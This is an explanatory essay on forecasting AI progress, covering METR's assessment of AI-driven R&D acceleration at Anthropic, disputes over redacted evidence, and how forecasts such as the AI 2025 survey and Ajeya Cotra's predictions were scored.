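| Early November | Amended prospectus for Anthropic's share sale | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold |

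In the 10 November prospectus, Anthropic cited its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not its observations of current models. Zinner points out that this is compatible with the previous day's system card, because the card covers one model and the prospectus covers the direction of the company's research. But Anthropic's statement gives no date for the expected speed-up, and a company that expects a doubling in the spring needs its safeguards far sooner than one that expects it in five years.

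According to Rodriguez, the precautions Anthropic planned to have in place by the time it reached the threshold include security strong enough to stop the best-resourced hackers and monitoring of everything that happens in its own AI development. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, its only comment on next steps was that it was evaluating the implications.

### METR's assessment from inside

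METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access, from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records, forecasts of a future model's results and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR did not ask to try the models itself. According to Brinsa, METR dated models by when most employees could use them, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of the unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October.

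Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of their case relies on the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

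METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 to AI, though it called this a subjective estimate. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI's share alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. In informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

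The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the pace is only about 1.4 times the old one if Mythos was a one-off jump from a larger training run. Buck Shlegeris replied that METR relied mainly on evidence that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which included only the benchmark scores. This may well be true, but readers who find Ord's argument convincing cannot check it against the missing evidence.

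METR said its estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks that a computer can grade, or because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow. It said the estimate may also be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again. Slow early progress also matters for the threshold, which compares the present with Anthropic's fastest sustained earlier rate. If that rate was higher than the one between March 2024 and October 2025, a doubling by METR's measure would be less than a doubling by Anthropic's.

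Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The public version also omits METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, giving only the conclusion that METR had seen nothing likely to block further progress within 12 months.

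### METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports

METR had criticized Anthropic's risk reports before. In February 2026 the company argued that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as negative. The company also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on evidence the public could not see.

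Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was better in one respect, because it covers an internal model, Model 2, alongside Mythos 5. But the public version was more reassuring than the private one. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was literally correct, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. A difference of 0.03 is negligible when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, and a company that published its estimate with a range would not have to defend a claim that the estimate falls on one side of a threshold.

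In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, 113 days later, so people outside the company did not get an early warning. By then, Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4. If it was progressing at twice its earlier pace, those 113 days would have brought as much progress as more than seven months did before.

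### Checking a forecast that depends on secrets

A developer has reasons to skew such a forecast either low or high. A low estimate postpones expensive security work and avoids alarming regulators. A high one can impress investors and support a call for the whole industry to slow down, like the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made that September. The two versions of the August report suggest skewing towards a low estimate. The November statement leaned high, and it appeared in a document for prospective shareholders, where a company has legal reasons to disclose risks early.

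Some errors have causes other than incentives, and even an honest developer can be late to notice an acceleration, which is another argument for a wide margin. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic admitted that it had not always spotted past accelerations promptly and might miss future ones. Zvi observes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

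Outside review is the usual answer, but its value depends on the terms of access and publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything. The November assessment drew on far more data, but Anthropic could still refuse individual requests and did so in a few cases. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations. But METR depends on companies for access, and a company that dislikes one report can decline to take part in the next.

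Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it and worsen the risk that worried METR. This is a serious argument against full publication, but a weak one against showing the evidence to officials who must keep it confidential. Governments already receive some information this way under EU and California rules, and Zvi endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

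McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, and he cited the assessment as a good example of why the company plans to host embedded outside evaluators. Evaluators who are on site when a model first goes into internal use could shorten the delay of almost four months, if they can publish a warning without waiting for a full review.

After the February report, METR made the more modest recommendation of larger staff surveys with finer answer options, and more evidence that changes before the risk does. A developer could also give an evaluator a dated forecast of when it expects to cross each threshold, to be published a year later, when the commercial secrets in it would be worth much less. Anthropic has already shown METR its forecasts for a future model, so this would mostly require agreeing on when to publish them.

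## Scoring the forecast

Scoring a forecast requires establishing what happened and working out how wrong the forecast was. Both are harder for AI forecasts, because the best result may come from a model nobody can buy, and the test may have changed since the forecast. A good example is a survey of forecasts for 2025 by AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, in which the same people predicted benchmark scores, a company's risk ratings, revenue and public opinion.

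### The AI Digest survey

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If that outlook affected their answers, respondents should have overestimated progress.

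| Question | Baseline | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = a strong reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
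| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, with one overestimate and two clear underestimates. They predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than the 87% of problems that at least one model had solved in Epoch AI's own tests. On Cybench, some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They were wrong about what companies would publish, which made the capability forecast look too cautious.

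Forecasters also answered four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity and a 65% chance of the same rise in model autonomy, and both happened within months. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median was 30% for a rise from medium to high, which Epoch AI counts as having happened. Many respondents had doubted that a model could help a beginner make such a weapon. The fourth question, on persuasion, has no outcome because OpenAI stopped tracking that risk.

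Over a third of the people who answered a typical question also gave an 80% interval, a range that should contain the true value four times in five. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the true value, but on revenue only 58% did. The forecasters were overconfident about revenue, although a single surprising result counts against everyone who answered the same question.

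### What o3 did to the starting point

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three weeks after the survey opened, but had not yet released it. The survey's rules allowed unreleased systems, provided that the computing for a task cost no more than a human's wages for the same task. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what o3 had cost to run, so Binksmith and colleagues estimated the cost and listed o3's 24% on FrontierMath as unconfirmed.

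That announcement makes the nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast much less impressive. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, less than a point from the outcome, but it pooled two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. Epoch AI puts the median of the forecasts made before the announcement about 30% below the outcome, and the median of the later ones about 10% above it. The first figure fits the organisers' account only if it means percentage points, so the earlier group's median was roughly 11% and the later group's was probably around 51%. The earlier group's median was already out of date by the end of 2024, a year before the date it was forecasting.

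Prediction market traders also had trouble forecasting benchmark scores. The Manifold market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* replaced an earlier one whose score ranges AI had already exceeded. At one point, traders in the new market gave only a 9% probability to the range that contained the final score.

People still disagree about the baseline for SWE-bench Verified. Binksmith and colleagues rejected o3's 71.7% because it was the best of five attempts, and an engineer usually can't use the hidden tests to choose which attempt to submit. By their rules, the best score rose from 55% to 62% during December and reached 70% by May. But the AI Futures Project, which includes two of the survey's organisers, used 72% as the starting point when it graded the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario had predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%,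 so the gain from 72% was a fifth of what was predicted. A commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* argued that the public leaderboard had stood at about 62% to 65% when the scenario came out. If the starting point was 65%, the gain was almost half of what was predicted.

Forecasters who answered after the o3 announcement did better overall. Eli Lifland reports that 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered before it and 275 after. He also gives his colleagues' ranks, which allow a partial comparison of the two groups. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall and eighth among the early forecasters, so the top 41 included eight early forecasters (6% of that group) and 33 late ones (12%). Thomas Larsen came 16th overall and 14th among the late forecasters, so the top 16 included only two early forecasters. One of them was Ajeya Cotra, who answered a week before the announcement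 and came third.

The ranks can't isolate the effect of o3. They cover every question, including those on revenue and public opinion, where o3 provided little information. People who answered in January had also seen several more weeks of other news, and they may have been different kinds of forecasters from those who answered earlier.

### Faults found at settlement

Two of the baselines were wrong. The organisers gave 35% as the best score on Cybench because they did not know that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If forecasters had added the same 27 points to the correct baseline, they would have predicted 72% and halved their error.

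The revenue baseline combined figures from different months. OpenAI's part dated from August 2024, and by December the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion, not the baseline's $4.7 billion. The outcome was 1.9 times the median forecast of $16 billion. The old baseline accounts for a factor of about 1.36 and faster growth than forecast for 1.4, so the two contributed almost equally. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to growth, because many forecasters wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple. But the median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline they saw. Some may also have reasoned from OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion for 2025, which was on the same page. A newer baseline would have helped those forecasters less.

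OSWorld changed so much during the year that it is hard to say what its final score measures. Its maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* compared the original with the revised version, OSWorld-Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored up to 28% on the original and 36% on the revision, while OpenAI's computer-use model fell from 36% to 31%. Lifland first said he would settle the question using his best estimate of the score on the original, but the final settlement appears to have used the revision.

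Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The traders' comments suggest the error arose because the leaderboard's default view showed only one class of system, while the question covered any system. The correction moved the result into a different range on Manifold, which changed who won the bets. It also put AI just above the 72.4% that computer science students had scored, instead of six points below, although the students had worked on the original tasks.

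The RE-Bench forecast was settled using Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13, which covers only five of the seven tasks. Nobody had published a comparable score for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better. The two missing tasks could raise or lower Gemini 3 Pro's score. If it had averaged 0.5 on them, its full score would have been 0.95, and the median forecast of 1.1 would have been too high instead of slightly too low.

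On the risk ratings, the median forecaster's score depends heavily on how one question is settled. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework that the questions referred to. Binksmith and colleagues then expected to leave the weapons question unsettled, because the new framework tracks those risks differently. Epoch AI later recorded a Yes, since GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard. The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On cybersecurity and autonomy alone, the median forecaster averages 0.14, which is good. With the weapons question included as a Yes, the average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

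Even the public opinion question had more than one possible answer. The outcome of 0.625% averages several months of polling, while Cotra gives 1% for December 2025. The median forecast of 2% was higher than both figures.

Lifland decided how to settle the questions, chose the scoring method and entered forecasts himself. He disclosed this and kept his own name off the leaderboard, but it would be better for someone who hadn't entered a forecast to settle disputes like the one over OSWorld.

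### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra reviewed her 2025 forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had predicted revenue of about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure. She had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which was close to $17 billion. But she declined to take credit, because she had reached her number by multiplying the baseline for annualised revenue, and the multiple was too small.

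In new forecasts published in January 2026, she expected METR's longest reported 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record was then just under five hours. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her forecast because recent progress might have been faster than that trend.

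Cotra abandoned the forecast in early March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. METR's tasks included 19 software engineering jobs that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, guessed that the true figure for time horizon would pass 100 hours by December. Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

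The outcome depends on which models count, since the restricted Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, while the publicly available Opus 4.6 reached about 12. METR's version 1.1 tasks can't measure reliably above 16 hours, so they couldn't properly test Cotra's median. A result of "at least 16 hours" shows only that the outcome was above her 20th percentile. The much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November can test higher values. Cotra had expected METR to need new tasks, but a figure from a new set isn't strictly comparable with the five hours she started from. Her forecast of capability was probably much too low, though published results may never prove it.

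Forecasters usually measure time-horizon errors in doublings, so predicting 24 hours when the true value is 96 is as bad as predicting 12 when it is 48. According to Fithian's analysis, this is fair only for tasks longer than half an hour. Between two minutes and half an hour, an error of two doublings is a much smaller mistake about capability.

Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks. For each of five fields, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and one with about a 20% chance. The table gives their status on 13 August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

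| Field | Task at about 80% | Status | Task at about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film of festival quality | Not done |
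| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

Cotra's probabilities implied about four successes in the easier column and one in the harder column by December. By August, with four and a half months left, AI had achieved about three of the easier milestones and arguably one of the harder ones. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so progress may be slower on messier work.

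She doubted the mathematics paper only because readers had told her that AI agents could not explain their results well enough. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September settled any question about the mathematics itself. She asked two AI models whether the birthday party had happened. One thought it probably had, without anybody documenting it, and the other thought it had not. An unreported task can make a forecast look too high, and an unreleased model can make one look too low.

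### A procedure for scoring

A forecaster can avoid most of these faults by doing some of the scoring work before the deadline:

1. Record the stage and dates of every result used as a baseline: when the system first had the ability, when its developer announced it and when the public could use it. Note who ran the test, how many attempts the system had and what they cost.
2. Make separate forecasts for research results and for publicly released models, using the same test and deadline.
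3. Write down what a simple extrapolation predicts for each, and what no change would mean.
4. At the deadline, settle both forecasts by the same rules, and leave time for corrections before declaring a score final.
5. Compare the errors to find out whether the forecaster misjudged capability or the timing of releases.

The 2025 survey shows why simple extrapolation belongs on the list. According to Binksmith and colleagues, the background page gave OpenAI's annualised revenue as $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, a 2.25-fold increase in eight months. Two more eight-month periods at that rate give $18.2 billion for December 2025. Extending Anthropic's growth from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024 gives another $6.3 billion. The total is $24.5 billion even without xAI, much closer to the outcome than the median forecast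 of $16 billion. However, the choice of dates matters, because extrapolating only from OpenAI's growth between June and August 2024 would have given less than $6 billion for that company. On public concern, predicting no change would have missed by about 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast missed by almost 1.4.

In this invented example, the best public model scores 30% on a benchmark at the start of a year, and an internal model that its developer has just announced scores 40%. Scores have been rising by 2 points a month, but the forecaster expects them to rise by 2.5 points a month and expects internal models to stay 10 points ahead of public ones.

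| Models counted (invented figures) | Start of year | Simple trend | Forecast | Outcome | Trend's error | Forecast's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, released or not | 40% | 64% | 70% | 76% | 12 points too low | 6 points too low |
| Public models only | 30% | 54% | 60% | 52% | 2 points too high | 8 points too high |

The forecaster underestimated capability, though by less than the trend did, and expected releases to come sooner than they did. Somebody who checked only public models would see only that the forecast was too high, and so would call the forecaster too optimistic about AI and prefer the trend. The initial gap of 10 points was five months of progress at the old pace. At the faster pace that the forecaster expected, the same gap is only four months, so the forecast assumed slightly quicker releases. The actual gap was 24 points, or eight months at the actual pace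 of three points a month.

Faster progress would have widened the gap to 12 points even with a four-month lag, so the longer lag accounts for the other 12. For next year, the forecaster should expect slightly faster research and much slower releases. Without separate forecasts for research and releases, the forecaster might have lowered the research estimate, which was already too low.

The best internal score at the deadline may not become public until months later. A forecaster can settle the public version first and give the research version a provisional score based on what companies have disclosed. Somebody should check the provisional score again a year later. According to Zvi, adding newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

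Errors in percentage points, dollars and hours are difficult to combine. The AI Futures Project converts each one into a pace, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as the forecast and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, AI 2027, published in April 2025, predicted that a leading company would be valued at $500 billion that June. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication instead of two, so the pace was about one-third.

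A pace is easy to understand, but a combined pace depends heavily on how its parts are weighted. The group's headline figure of about 65% gives each category equal weight. Counting each prediction equally gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because almost half of the predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The group also found an error in a graph it had published. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against the mistaken curve, but at 1.04 times when measured against the curve the group had meant to draw.

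Forecasts without probabilities are even harder to score. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Half credit makes a larger difference for the ten predictions made in 2025, where two hits and five partial hits give either 20% or 45%. These rates don't show how skilled the forecasters were, because a 48% success rate would be excellent if the predicted events were unlikely but poor if they were very likely.

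### Impressive models and useful ones

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that AI models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The survey can test this, because the same people forecast both benchmark scores and revenue.

Epoch AI thinks the results largely support him, except possibly on revenue. The results only weakly support the half of the saying about benchmarks. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. The scores rose about as fast as the whole group predicted, and the group included people with fairly long timelines.

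Revenue contradicts the other half of Patel's claim. A group that was unusually optimistic about AI predicted only about half of what revenue would be a year later. Even with the better baseline, revenue grew 4.75-fold, while the median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. Cotra and the AI 2027 scenario also erred in the opposite direction from the one Patel described, overestimating scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimating revenue. AI 2027 was close on OpenAI's revenue, though, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was $20 billion.

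Revenue measures whether people will pay for help, and Patel's saying is more accurate when "useful" means able to do a job alone. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Naam compared time horizons inferred from that index with measurements of work inside companies. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as the one Google measured.

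OpenAI's figures show that its researchers value coding agents highly even though the agents often fail when working alone. In October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. When the company asked researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. When it asked separately about their team's staff, the median was 40%. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September.

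For 2026, Eli Lifland and his colleagues added a question on how much AI speeds up its users' work. An agent that needs constant supervision can still score well on this measure, so the measure may track revenue more closely than it tracks an agent's ability to work alone.
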